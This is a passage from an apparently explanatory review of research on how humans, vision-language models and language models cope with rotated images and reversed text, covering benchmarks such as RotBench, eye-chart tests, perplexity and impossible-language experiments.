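De Caro and Reeves asked whether the extra time comes before recognition. In their experiment, which Reeves describes, people saw a drawing for about 16 milliseconds, then a blank screen, then a mask of random lines. They judged whether a name matched the object and whether an arrow matched its orientation. Apart from a slight advantage for upright drawings, people needed the same time before the mask to identify the object at every angle, though they needed longer to judge its orientation the more it was tilted. De Caro and Reeves concluded that people recognise a tilted object as fast as an upright one, and Reeves suggests that they then take longer to answer, perhaps to double-check.

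If so, hurried people should do equally well at every angle, but Ollikka and colleagues found that they don't. Two earlier experiments with brief, masked pictures also count against it. In *The effects of plane rotation on the recognition of brief masked pictures*, Lawson and Jolicoeur (1998) found that rotation made recognition less efficient, and more so when the wrong answers looked similar to the right one. *The effect of prior experience on recognition thresholds for plane-disoriented pictures* (1999) reports the same general result for people choosing among 126 written names.

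The similarity of the wrong answers to the right one may explain why these findings differ. A rough impression could be enough to tell a tilted rabbit from a tilted kettle, but not from a tilted squirrel. Ollikka and colleagues used tempting wrong names, which would have made rotation impair recognition more. Their objects also turned in depth, while those in Jolicoeur's naming experiments turned only in the plane. Lawson, Humphreys and Jolicoeur, in *The Combined Effects of Plane Disorientation and Foreshortening on Picture Naming*, found that both kinds of rotation make objects harder to identify, and that the effect of one didn't depend on the other.

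### Do people use extra processing steps?

The image networks in these tests take the same number of steps on every picture, whether it shows an upright chair or one that has fallen over. People take longer when an object is in an unusual pose, and Ollikka and colleagues suggest three things the brain might be doing in that extra time.

People might use a longer look to gather more evidence. Coarse and fine details reach the visual areas of the brain at different times, and the signals are noisy, so more time gives a clearer picture. People might also be using recurrence, in which later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones and the brain processes the same picture again. Earlier studies suggest that information mostly flows forwards for about the first 80 milliseconds and that feedback becomes important after that. A mask after 40 milliseconds would interrupt the feedback, while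 one after 150 milliseconds would leave time for some of it. Finally, the visual areas might exchange signals with other parts of the brain, including those that control eye movements, so that people can look at one part of the object after another.

Timing helps to separate these explanations. Exchanges with other parts of the brain probably begin at least 150 milliseconds after the first glance, which is too late to explain the improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds, though they could explain some of the later improvement. Gathering evidence and recurrence both fit the earlier improvement, and they may not be competing explanations, since feedback is one way a brain could gather evidence. Outside the laboratory, people can also tilt their heads or turn the object over.

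Practice made Jolicoeur's participants faster only with the particular objects they had practised, rather like a network that recognises a class only at angles close to those in its training. Yet they could still name new objects at unfamiliar angles, just more slowly. Perhaps people have a quick method for familiar views and a slower, more general one, and an ordinary image network has only the quick one.

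None of this shows that extra steps would help a network. Engineers had already built recurrent networks for other visual tasks, such as recognising partly hidden objects, but when Ollikka and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of none tested on unusual poses. A good test would let one network process the same picture for a varying number of steps. If the hypothesis is right, its answers for upright objects should settle early, while its answers for unusual poses should keep improving. The network would also need to outperform one without feedback that had the same training pictures and did the same amount of computation. Otherwise, the improvement might come from the extra computation rather than from going back over the picture.

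## Can vision-language models tell which way up an image is?

The best vision-language models of 2025 could usually tell an upside-down photograph from an upright one, but they often got the direction wrong when a photograph was turned on its side. Ollikka and colleagues tested a different skill, identifying objects in unusual poses.

Three abilities are easy to confuse, and a model can have one but lack another. Given an upside-down photograph of a dog, a model recognises the content if it answers "a dog", and it names the rotation if it answers "180 degrees". It predicts the outcome of a rotation if, given the upright photograph, it can work out what the photograph would look like upside down, for example that the dog's legs would point towards the top of the picture.

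### Naming the rotation

In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) rotated photographs counter-clockwise by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and asked models to choose the angle from those four options, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. They cropped every photograph to a square so that its shape wouldn't reveal whether it was on its side. They also left out pictures that look much the same in every orientation, such as a table top seen from directly above.

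The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the harder set of 50 photographs, in which the clues to orientation are subtle. One photograph shows a blank projector screen above some couches, and only the couches reveal which way is up.

| Viewer | Upright | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 41 | 81 | 59 |
| o3 | 100 | 45 | 70 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 50 | 72 | 40 |
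| GPT-4.1 | 95 | 63 | 85 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 65 | 85 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 23 | 50 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 96 | 38 | 48 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95 | 57 | 3 | 15 |
| Molmo-7B-O | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A perfect score on upright pictures is weak evidence that a model can tell which way up an image is. Molmo got every upright picture right and every other picture wrong, presumably because it always answered "0 degrees". Five models got at least 87% of the upright pictures and at least 70% of the pictures rotated 180 degrees right, which is better evidence because a model that always gave the same answer could not do both.

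GPT-4o recognises content much better than it names rotations. It chose the right name for 85% of Ollikka and colleagues' objects in unusual poses, but gave the right angle for only 21% of the photographs turned by 270 degrees. The comparison is rough because the tests used different pictures and a different number of options. A model might also name a rotation while recognising very little. The photographs that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both got right at every angle were often landscapes with a clear division between sky and ground, where the position of the sky is enough to identify the rotation.

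The human scores come from three computer-science students, one of whom co-wrote the paper. Niu and colleagues dropped any picture that at least two of the three got wrong, which could have raised the human scores, but they dropped only two pictures. The newest models in the table date from August 2025, so it doesn't show what current vision-language models can do.

### Which way is sideways?

A model that could detect when a picture was on its side, but guessed which way, would score about 50% at both 90 and 270 degrees, for a total of about 100. No model in the table exceeds that total. GPT-4o's two scores add up to 86, so its 65% at 90 degrees probably reflects a tendency to answer "90" rather than an ability to recognize that rotation.

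Niu and colleagues checked this with only sideways pictures and only the two sideways answers. GPT-4o answered "counter-clockwise" for 248 of the 300 pictures turned counter-clockwise and for 259 of the 300 turned clockwise. It was right 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. GPT-5 did much better, getting 78 of 100 right on the smaller set. Some of its errors in the main test came from labelling sideways pictures as upright or upside-down, answers that this test didn't allow.

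GPT-4o seems to favour the number 90 when it judges a picture's rotation. This is a simpler explanation of its results than Niu and colleagues' suggestion that such models may have a perceptual bias towards counter-clockwise turns. The researchers repeated their main test with angles measured clockwise, so that pictures previously labelled 270 degrees were now labelled 90. GPT-4o's accuracy on those pictures rose from 21% to 66%, although they lay the same way in both tests.

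This explains which answer GPT-4o defaults to, but not why it defaults to one. Symmetry may be part of the reason. If the left and right halves of an upright picture match, as they roughly do in a front view of a face, its two sideways versions are mirror images of each other. If the image-processing part of a vision-language model confuses left and right, as Jacob and colleagues' object-trained networks did, it will represent the two sideways versions similarly. Upright and upside-down pictures would be easier to tell apart, because they differ from top to bottom. Niu and colleagues didn't test this idea, and they leave open whether the image-processing part fails to supply the information or the language part fails to use it.

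Some errors may come from misunderstanding the terms for rotation. In one explanation, GPT-4o wrote that a picture fitted a 90-degree counter-clockwise turn but not a 270-degree clockwise turn, although these are the same turn. Misunderstood terms can't be the whole problem, at least for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, because its scores didn't consistently improve when Niu and colleagues showed it up to 40 example pictures labelled with the correct angles.

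Quarter turns are also an easy case. When Niu and colleagues turned pictures by any whole number of degrees and asked for the angle, GPT-4o's answers were off by 61 degrees on average and Qwen's by 89. Random answers would be off by 90 on average. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) also turns pictures in steps of one degree, and crops them to the centre to remove the blank areas that such turns leave.

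### What helped, and what didn't

Niu and colleagues gave the models extra information about each picture, including captions, maps of how far away everything was, outlines of the main objects, and lists of relations between objects, such as "cow left of farmer". None of it helped consistently. GPT-4o wrote the lists of relations separately for each turned picture, and the researchers hoped that an odd relation, such as a horse above its rider, would reveal the rotation.

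GPT-4o often described a sideways picture as though it were upright, so its list of relations contained nothing odd and was little help in working out the angle. About a third of the relations it listed for sideways pictures matched those it listed for the upright versions, compared with 16% for upside-down pictures.

Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step before answering raised its accuracy from 63% to 88% at 90 degrees but lowered it from 19% to 3% at 270, which looks more like a stronger preference for one answer than better perception. After Niu and colleagues trained Qwen on 1,000 other photographs, it recognised about 80% of upside-down pictures, up from 5% on the larger set of 300. But its scores at 90 and 270 degrees fluctuated, each rising as the other fell.

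Showing a model several versions of the picture worked better. In one experiment, the researchers put the picture and three copies, each turned further, into a single grid. They told the model to find the most familiar-looking version and work out the original's rotation from it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50% to 71% on pictures turned 90 degrees and from 40% to 74% on those turned 270 degrees. Weaker models mostly got worse. A simpler version of the experiment left out the instruction to work back from the familiar-looking version. Its prompt, as printed, describes two of the copies as turned by 270 degrees and none as turned by 90. This must be a mistake, and if the models received the same wording, it may have lowered their scores.

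Weaker models did benefit when they saw the copies one at a time and the researchers combined the answers by majority vote. Suppose a picture is 270 degrees from upright. The researchers turn it by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which leaves the copies at 270, 0, 90 and 180 degrees. If the model mistakes the first copy for a 90-degree turn but gets the others right, its answers are

90, 0, 90, 180.

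Subtracting the turn that the researchers added to each copy gives

90, −90, −90, −90.

A turn of −90 degrees is the same as a turn of 270, so 270 wins by three votes to one. With this method, GPT-4o scored between 80% and 88% at every angle, including 86% at 270 degrees, up from 21%. Qwen scored between 52% and 56%.

The method takes four times as much computation, and it relies on knowing in advance that the picture can be at only four angles. But it shows that GPT-4o's answers contained enough information to find the right angle most of the time. A single answer often didn't reveal the angle because GPT-4o tended to answer "90".

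### Predicting what a turned image would show

To test prediction, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, showed models a picture of a short string and asked what it would read after a 180-degree turn. The strings contain only characters that become other characters when upside down: 6 and 9 change places, as do b and q, and d and p. If ρ stands for this swap, the correct answer for a string of n characters is

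rot180(c₁c₂…cₙ) = ρ(cₙ)…ρ(c₂)ρ(c₁).

Rotating the string "bp6" by 180 degrees reverses the order of the characters and turns each one upside down. The 6 becomes a 9, the p becomes a d and the b becomes a q, so the correct answer is "9dq". One model answered "6pb", which has the right order but leaves the characters unrotated. Another answered "9pqb", which is one character too long.

The researchers tested nine open models, most of them small, on 342 strings. They also asked the models to read each string and, separately, its turned version. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the nine.

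| Model | Reading the original | Reading the turned version | Predicting the turned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 99.4 | 99.4 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-VL-9B | 96.2 | 96.2 | 2.3 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 95.3 | 96.5 | 6.1 |
| Gemma3-4B | 23.7 | 24.0 | 0.3 |

Seven of the nine models read both versions well, but none predicted more than 6.1% of the turned strings. The reading scores show that the models would have recognised the correct answer if they had seen it, but not that they can read upside-down text, because the turned strings look like ordinary upright ones. For example, the turned version of "bp6" looks like "9dq".

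The models may have made even their few correct predictions by copying the string they saw, since some strings, such as "69" and "bq", look the same after a 180-degree turn. Wang and colleagues included all 36 possible pairs of characters, six of which are unchanged by the turn. A model that copied every string would therefore score at least 6 out of 342, or 1.8%, which is close to what several of the models achieved.

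Rewording the question made little difference. One version explained that the order reverses and each character appears as its rotated counterpart, but the best score with it was only 3.2%. The models also failed when the researchers gave them the strings as text instead of pictures, and none of the six tested this way predicted more than 3.3% correctly. Misreading the images can't explain that failure, so at least part of the difficulty lies in carrying out the steps.

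Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on 68 pictures whose meaning changes when they are turned upside down. The models were right about 41% to 59% of the turned pictures when they saw them, and about 9% to 26% when they had to predict what they would show. The gap is less striking than for the strings because the models often failed to recognise the pictures. In a further test, the models had to pick the turned version from four pictures without naming anything. The best score was 26%, and guessing would give 25%.

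The researchers also examined Qwen3.5-VL-9B's internal state for signs that it had worked out the answer without giving it. While the model was predicting a turned string, this state was fairly similar to its state when it read the turned version after a prompt that mentioned rotation. But in the late layers, the original string became the more likely answer. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that information about the rotation may be present but doesn't reach the final answer.

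That reading is possible, but the similarity is weak evidence for it. Both situations included a picture and wording about rotation, which could make the internal states similar even if the model had inferred nothing. A useful comparison would have paired the same wording with the original picture, where the model only had to read the image.

### Reading an eye chart

An eye test for people who can't read the Roman alphabet uses only the letter E, turned so that its arms point right, left, up or down. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, 2026) tested Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini on such charts through their ordinary chat interfaces. The paper gives only these product names, and the researchers did not record the exact version at every session, so the results can't be tied to particular models.

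Each chart had 61 Es. The Es all pointed the same way on four charts and in varying directions on two. The researchers tested each product in a "Fast" mode and a "Thinking" mode, which reasons for longer before answering. The table shows the percentage of Es that each product read correctly.

| Product | All charts, Fast | All charts, Thinking | Es pointing up, Fast | Es pointing up, Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
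| GPT | 97.0 | 93.3 | 96.6 | 97.5 |
| Grok | 64.1 | 96.6 | 64.3 | 100 |
| Claude | 76.3 | 78.9 | 0.0 | 35.1 |
| Gemini | 43.0 | 64.4 | 0.0 | 6.8 |

All four products scored between 88% and 100% on the chart of right-pointing Es. A right-pointing E is the normal letter, so this chart resembles the upright photographs in *RotBench*, and a product can again score high by favouring one answer. In Fast mode, Gemini read only 11% of left-pointing Es and 1.4% of down-pointing Es correctly, and when it was wrong, it usually answered "right". Its high score on the right-pointing chart is therefore weak evidence that it can see direction.

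Claude's failure was more specific. In Fast mode, it read the left-pointing and down-pointing charts almost perfectly but got every E on the up-pointing chart wrong, mostly by answering "down". Yet it read 98.7% of the Es correctly on mixed-direction charts. If a fair number of those pointed up, Claude could tell up from down when a chart included both, and failed only when every E pointed up.

Longer reasoning corrected most of Grok's errors but increased its typical response time from 8 to 85 seconds. It also helped Gemini, made little difference to Claude overall, and slightly lowered GPT's score. An explicit rule for working out the direction from the letter's shape raised Grok's Fast score from 52% to 77% but lowered Claude's and Gemini's scores by 8 to 13 points.

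The interface mattered even more for Claude. Given the same charts and the same prompt, which included the rule, Claude read the up-pointing chart perfectly through Anthropic's programming interface but scored about zero through the chat interface in Fast mode. The two interfaces may differ in how they resize images, what hidden instructions they add and which version of the model they use. The study couldn't separate these possible causes, but the result shows that Claude can recognise an E that points up.

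These percentages are less precise than their margins of error suggest, because Wasif and colleagues treated all 50,420 judgements as independent. In Fast mode, the products gave the same answer for every E in at least 96% of the trials with single-direction charts. One mistake usually produced 61 wrong answers, so the number of trials, 920, better reflects how much evidence there is. This repetition also makes consistency a poor check on accuracy. In Fast mode, Gemini was almost perfectly consistent but wrong more than half the time.

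### Views from a robot's cameras

A camera on a robot's gripper turns with the gripper, so a model that controls the robot may have to interpret sideways or upside-down views. In *Seeing Across Views*, Feng, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,708 questions about robot scenes, each photographed from more than one viewpoint. Some questions were about the positions of objects and others about what the robot should do next. Each question had five options, so guessing would get about 20% right.

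People answered 91% of the questions correctly, compared with 56% for GPT-5, 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31% for GPT-4.1. Small open models such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B scored at about chance. So if Qwen's score held steady on upside-down camera views, that would not mean it can handle them.

*RotBench* gives some reason to expect that models will have trouble when the camera is turned, since a model that mistakes a sideways view for an upright one will also mistake "above" for "beside". *Toward Comprehensive 3D Grounding* (2026) reports related errors in OG-VLM, a model that estimates which way objects in a scene face. Turning the view by 180 degrees mainly increased its errors about horizontal direction. The paper attributes the model's sensitivity to rotation to its reliance on upright scenes, and suggests training it on rotated views or telling it which way gravity acts.

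### Letting a model turn the picture

A vision-language model with a tool for rotating images could turn a picture by 90 degrees, look again, and repeat until the picture looked upright. Niu and colleagues partly tested this idea in their voting experiment, although they rotated the copies and combined the answers themselves. GPT-4o's high scores suggest that it could use such a tool well.

The tool would help only if the model noticed that an image was the wrong way up, and this was one of the things the weaker models in *RotBench* couldn't do. Molmo apparently took every picture to be upright, so it would never start turning them. Qwen tended to call upside-down pictures upright, so it would probably leave most of them as they were.

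A model with a rotation tool would not need to predict how Wang and colleagues' strings look when rotated. It could turn the picture of "bp6" and read "9dq", and most of the nine models could already read such strings. A high score would then show that the model can use the tool when needed and read the result, which may be enough for a practical application. To find out whether a model can predict the result of a rotation, researchers would have to withhold the tool or record when the model used it. That is hard to do through a chat interface. Wasif and colleagues list access to tools among the possible differences between Claude's two interfaces, but they could not isolate its effect.

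## Can language models read reversed text?

Language models trained on ordinary text are much worse at predicting reversed text. Models trained on reversed text from the start predict it almost as well as models trained on ordinary text predict ordinary text, and in some experiments just as well. These results are easy to misread because researchers reverse text in several ways, some of which change more than the order.

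### Letters, words and tokens

Most of these studies use GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Examples in *Mission* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) show that in the sentence "He cleans his bookshelf", GPT-2 treats each of the first three words as one token but splits "bookshelf" into three, "books", "he" and "lf". Reversing the order of the words, the tokens or the letters therefore gives three different results.

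| Unit | Reversed sentence |
|---|---|
| Letter | flehskoob sih snaelc eH |
| Word | bookshelf his cleans He |
| Token | lf he books his cleans He |

Reversing the order of words leaves every word intact, so a model only has to handle the unusual order. Reversing the order of tokens also keeps short, common words intact but puts the pieces of longer words in reverse order, though the model has still seen each token in training.

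Text reversed letter by letter is much harder for a model to read than a person might expect. Before a model receives any text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, using a fixed vocabulary of letter sequences that were common in the text it learned from. "Books" is common in English and "skoob" is not, so the tokeniser might cut "flehskoob" ("bookshelf" reversed) into "fle", "hsk" and "oob". The model receives a number for each token, and nothing in the number for "oob" indicates that it is "boo" backwards. A person can read the line from right to left and find the same letters, but the model gets a longer string of mostly unfamiliar tokens.

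A model that fails on letter-reversed text may do so because of the encoding, not the order. Researchers can avoid this problem by reversing the order of the tokens instead of the letters, which leaves the tokens themselves unchanged. They can also train a new tokeniser on reversed text, which will learn "skoob" as easily as the old one learned "books", but they then have to train a new model to use it.

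### Perplexity

Most of these studies measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it can answer questions about it. The usual measure is perplexity. If a text has n tokens and the model gives the i-th token a probability of p_i just before seeing it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p_i).

A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty. A perplexity of 3 means it was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. Some researchers instead report the loss, which is the natural logarithm of the perplexity.

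*Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) gives an example of what reversal should do to perplexity. Suppose a model learns only from the 81 multiplications of two digits from 1 to 9, such as 3 × 4 = 12, all equally common. Reading forwards, a perfect model gives the 3 and the 4 a probability of 1/9 each. The answer is then certain, so the 1 and the 2 each get a probability of 1.

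Reading backwards, the model meets the 2 first. Twelve of the 81 answers end in 2, four of those twelve are 12, and one of the four multiplications that make 12 has 4 as its second number. After that, the 3 is certain. The probabilities multiply to the same total in both directions:

forwards: 1/9 × 1/9 × 1 × 1 = 1/81

backwards: 12/81 × 4/12 × 1/4 × 1 = 1/81

With four digits to predict, the perplexity is the fourth root of 81, which is 3 in either direction. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* that a text's perplexity is the same in any fixed token order, as long as the model's probabilities are exactly right. If a forward model and a backward model differ in perplexity, either at least one has learned the probabilities imperfectly or the comparison is unfair.

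Comparing two models' perplexities is unfair if the models use different tokenisers. Suppose both give a text a total probability of 1/64. If one splits the text into three tokens and the other into six, their perplexities are 4 and 2, although they predicted the text equally well.

### Trained models and new ones

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models*, reversed whole paragraphs and documents token by token. They continued training Llama2-7B, a model with seven billion weights already trained on a large amount of ordinary text, on either forward or reversed text. The loss on reversed text started high and fell within a few steps, but it stayed above the loss on forward text.

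When they repeated the experiment with random starting weights, the losses for the two directions were almost identical throughout training in English, German, Korean and Arabic. Llama's difficulty therefore came from what it had already learned rather than from its design. Similarly, the networks trained only on inverted faces did better with inverted faces than with upright ones.

Yu and colleagues write that existing models "cannot understand" reversed text, but their experiment doesn't show that much. They measured how well Llama predicted the next token and did not ask it what the reversed passages meant. A model could be bad at continuing a reversed news story and still recognize that the story was about a football match.

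Even when average losses are equal, individual texts can be easier to predict in one direction. Yu and colleagues found that more than half of the texts they compared were easier backwards, including an article about ladybirds in the garden. A repetitive page from a software manual was easier forwards. They suspected that coherent writing is easier to predict backwards, and used the difference to choose better training data. Further training on a billion tokens of text that was easier backwards raised Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 45.3% to 46.2%. Training on a billion tokens from the other end of the range lowered it to 41.4%. Llama read both sets of texts forwards, so these results are evidence about the quality of the texts, not about reading in reverse.

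### Neuroscience papers spelled backwards

Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) provide a better test of content in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*. They trained GPT-2 models of three sizes from scratch on twenty years of neuroscience publications, about 1.3 billion tokens. For the backward models, they reversed every text letter by letter and trained a new tokeniser on the result, so the reversed text was not split into fragments of forward words.

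The test was BrainBench, a set of 200 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each abstract has an altered version with different but plausible findings, such as a decrease in an activity that actually increased. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's answer. The backward models received both versions with the letters in reverse order.

The backward models did slightly better than the forward ones, though not significantly. The smallest matched the average of 171 neuroscientists who had taken the test, and the largest beat it. The results show no sign that reversal hurt performance, but with only three sizes of model, the statistical test could have missed a moderate difference between the two directions.

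The neuroscientists read the abstracts in normal English, so the comparison with them doesn't show how well people cope with reversed text. It also doesn't show that a model can read backwards in the way a person might, because the backward models were trained only on reversed text. Like the three-pixel classifier with its weights in reverse order, they were fitted to the reversed arrangement.

The backward models did have higher perplexities than the forward ones, both on the abstracts and on other papers they hadn't trained on, but the comparison is unreliable because the two kinds of model had different tokenisers. Luo and colleagues also checked whether the models and neuroscientists found the same abstracts difficult. The correlation with neuroscientists was weak for the forward models (0.13) and weaker still for the backward ones (0.05), while the models' correlations with each other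 averaged 0.69. All the models seem to have picked the right abstracts for reasons that had little to do with what neuroscientists found easy or hard.

### The small advantage of reading forwards

Papadopoulos and colleagues compared the two directions under more closely matched conditions. For each comparison, they trained two models with the same design and settings on the same text, one to predict the next token and the other to predict the previous one. The table shows how much higher the backward model's loss was.

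| Weights in the model (millions) | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | −0.33% | +0.15% |
| 13.7 | +0.10% | +0.63% |
| 22.0 | +0.11% | +1.49% |
| 55.6 | +0.26% | +1.64% |
| 162 | +0.49% | +2.07% |
| 405 | +0.76% | +2.65% |

For the largest model, the difference in perplexity is about 2% for English and 8% for French. That is small, but it appeared in every language tested, including Turkish, Vietnamese and Finnish, and in older types of network. It also grew when the models received more of the surrounding text, which suggests that it depends on connections between distant words.

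The tokeniser could have caused the advantage, because it had been trained on forward text. To check, Papadopoulos and colleagues reversed their Greek and French texts letter by letter and trained new tokenisers on the reversed text. The model that read in the language's natural direction still had the advantage.

Their explanation is that some things are harder to work out in one direction than in the other, even when no information is missing. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is very hard. They trained models on lines that gave two primes and then their product. The lowest possible total loss on a line was 17.6 in either direction. The forward model ended about 4.6 above this and the backward model more than 12 above it. Finzi and colleagues' rows of cells, described earlier, show a similar asymmetry.

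Ordinary prose contains few products of primes. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that languages change in ways that make them easier to learn in the forward direction, because listeners hear them in that order. Their supporting experiments used artificial codes, so this remains a conjecture for real languages. They also leave open whether video has a similar asymmetry.

Luo and colleagues returned to the question in 2025 with stricter controls, and listed their own 2024 study among those with methodological flaws. They trained 27 GPT-2 models on neuroscience papers in forward, backward or scrambled order, using the same tokeniser throughout and the same scrambled order for every text. The forward models again had slightly lower perplexities than the backward ones, and the gap widened with model size, from 0.19 standard deviations to 0.67. Scrambling, which unlike reversal separates neighbouring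 words, raised perplexity far more, by over two standard deviations at every size.

They also criticise the other 2024 studies described here. Their most interesting objection is that several left out a marker at the start of each text. Without one, a model has nothing to predict the first token from, so the researchers don't score that prediction. In the example of 3 × 4 = 12, this removes a factor of 1/9 from the forward probability and 12/81 from the backward one, leaving 1/9 and 1/12, so two perfect models appear to differ.

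One missing prediction hardly matters in a text of a thousand tokens. It could matter in short sentences, where the forward model skips the opening word, which is harder to predict than the full stop that the backward model skips. Another objection is that Papadopoulos and colleagues retrained their tokeniser on reversed text. This objection is weaker, because they did so only as a side check and the result agreed with their main one.

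### Reversal as an "impossible" language

The linguist Noam Chomsky and others have claimed that language models learn languages no human could, and just as easily as real ones. If so, they argue, we can't learn much about human language from the models. Kallini and colleagues tested the claim by altering English in various ways and training GPT-2 from scratch five times on each version, using about as much text as a child might hear.

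Two of their versions involve reversal. In one, they reversed all the tokens of each sentence. In the other, they put a marker at a random place in the sentence and reversed only the tokens after it, so "He cleans his bookshelf" might become "He cleans his [marker] lf he books". Because a randomly placed marker is hard to predict, they also put markers in the fully reversed sentences and in a control version with normal word order.

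The control had the lowest perplexity, followed by partial and then full reversal. But both reversals were much closer to their control than most shuffled versions were to theirs. Kallini and colleagues plot these results without giving exact figures. They suggest that GPT-2 is biased towards languages in which words that help to predict each other are close together. That would explain why reversal raises perplexity so little, since it doesn't change the distance between any two words.

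*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for GPT-2 and larger models. The table shows how much each change raised perplexity compared with the same model's control.

| Model | Full reversal | Partial reversal | Random shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | +1.1% | +9.9% | +83.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | −0.5% | +7.6% | +88.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | −0.5% | +6.9% | +91.8% |
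| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | not reported | +5.5% | +33.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights | not reported | +2.9% | +39.3% |

Here full reversal is easier for the model than partial reversal, the opposite of what Kallini and colleagues found. It makes sense that partial reversal is harder, because the model has to change direction in the middle of a sentence, where the last word now follows one that may have been far from it in the original. The differences for full reversal are too small to mean much. In another set of results in the same paper, fully reversed text had a slightly higher perplexity than the control (5.07 against 5.00).

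Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on meaning and less on grammar, and so can master impossible languages. But the Llama and Qwen models had already learned from trillions of tokens of ordinary text before they were trained on altered English. The experiment therefore shows how well a trained model adapts to reversal, rather than how easily a large model would learn a reversed language from scratch. The comparison within the Qwen family is fairer because those models had the same amount of earlier training, and in that comparison partial reversal did hurt larger models less.

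Llama 3.2 ended up with no penalty for full reversal, whereas Yu and colleagues' Llama2 still had a small one. One possible reason is that Jia and colleagues reversed each sentence separately, keeping the sentences in their normal order, while Yu and colleagues reversed whole documents. Another is that Jia and colleagues' control text contained unfamiliar markers, while Yu and colleagues compared reversed text with the kind of text Llama2 already knew.

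Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, extended the experiment to nine languages. In seven of them, GPT-2 learned the real language no more easily than a fully reversed version, and in two of those seven, English and Italian, it learned the reversed version more easily. Across all 54 combinations of language and change, it learned the real language more easily in 28, about the number expected by chance.

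Their set-up differed from that of Kallini and colleagues, as they acknowledge. For example, they used Wikipedia text and a tokeniser that splits only at spaces, so reversing by token was the same as reversing by word. Their reported computing time implies that they trained just one model for each version of each language. Many pairs of learning curves nearly coincide, and without repeat runs one can't tell whether the small gaps between them would go the same way again. The coin-toss result may partly reflect this, but it still counts against a strong preference for real languages.

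*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a much larger gap, with a final GPT-2 loss of 1.81 on reversed text and 0.83 on natural text. But judging by its figures, training on reversed text lasted only about 150 steps, compared with 3,000 in the two studies above. Yu and colleagues saw the loss on reversed text drop steeply early in training, so a model stopped that soon may not have finished learning.

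How much this matters for Chomsky's claim depends on whether reversed English is impossible for people to learn. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) notes that full reversal isn't considered impossible for humans. Phrases stay together when a sentence is reversed, and only their internal order changes. Kallini and colleagues point out that reversal would disrupt how pronouns refer back to names, since "Anna lost her keys" would put "her" before "Anna". That might be awkward, but it is much less disruptive than shuffling the words at random.

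Other replies are about impossible languages in general. *Anything Goes?* (2025) found that GPT-2 tends to learn real languages better than altered ones, but that real Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexities than English with its words shuffled in groups of three. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that the altered languages that are hard for models to learn are just more complex or more random. Reversal fits that argument, because it adds neither complexity nor randomness, and models learn it with little or no difficulty.

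### What people find difficult

According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, Claude Shannon asked people in 1951 to guess the next letter of a text or, working backwards, the previous one. Guessing backwards seemed "subjectively much more difficult", but the scores were "only slightly poorer".

The result is surprisingly close to what Papadopoulos and colleagues found in models, though the similarity is limited. Shannon's volunteers had a lifetime of practice with forward text and almost none with backward text, so they were more like Llama2 before its extra training than like a model trained from scratch. They could also take their time and use what they knew about spelling. And guessing a missing letter isn't the same as reading, since someone can be good at supplying the letter before "-ookshelf" and still read a page of reversed print slowly.

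People who have to read a page of reversed text can start from the other end of each line and read it as ordinary text.

### Putting the text back in order

A model that reasons in writing before it answers could similarly write a reversed question out in the normal order before answering it. If the text is reversed by word, the model only has to copy the words in the opposite order. Reversal by letter also requires information about which letters each token contains, which the model's input doesn't give directly. A model can fail even on a short string, as Wang and colleagues' test with rotated characters showed.

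*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tests a related ability by shuffling the words within each line of a model's written reasoning and having the model answer from the shuffled version. According to its full title, reasoning models "can extract answers" from such material, but this doesn't show that they restore the order first. If the words "total", "is" and "42" are all on the last line, a model can find the answer without reconstructing the sentence.

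Researchers could test whether a model restores reversed text by giving it questions reversed by letter, by word and by token, and checking whether its written reasoning contains the original question. They could then make it answer immediately, without written reasoning, and measure how much its accuracy falls. A large fall would mean that the model depends on writing the question out. If it still answers well, it can either read the reversed text directly or restore it internally. The questions would have to depend on word order, such as who bit whom, because a model can often guess what a question is about from a few of its words.

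### The reversal curse

The "reversal curse" concerns how models recall facts, not whether they can read reversed text. A model that learns "A is B" during training may fail to answer correctly when asked what B is. Suppose a model learns from many pages that an invented composer, Mara Venn, wrote an opera called *The Glass Kite*, always with her name first. It may answer correctly when asked what Mara Venn wrote, but not when asked who wrote *The Glass Kite*, even though both questions are in ordinary English.

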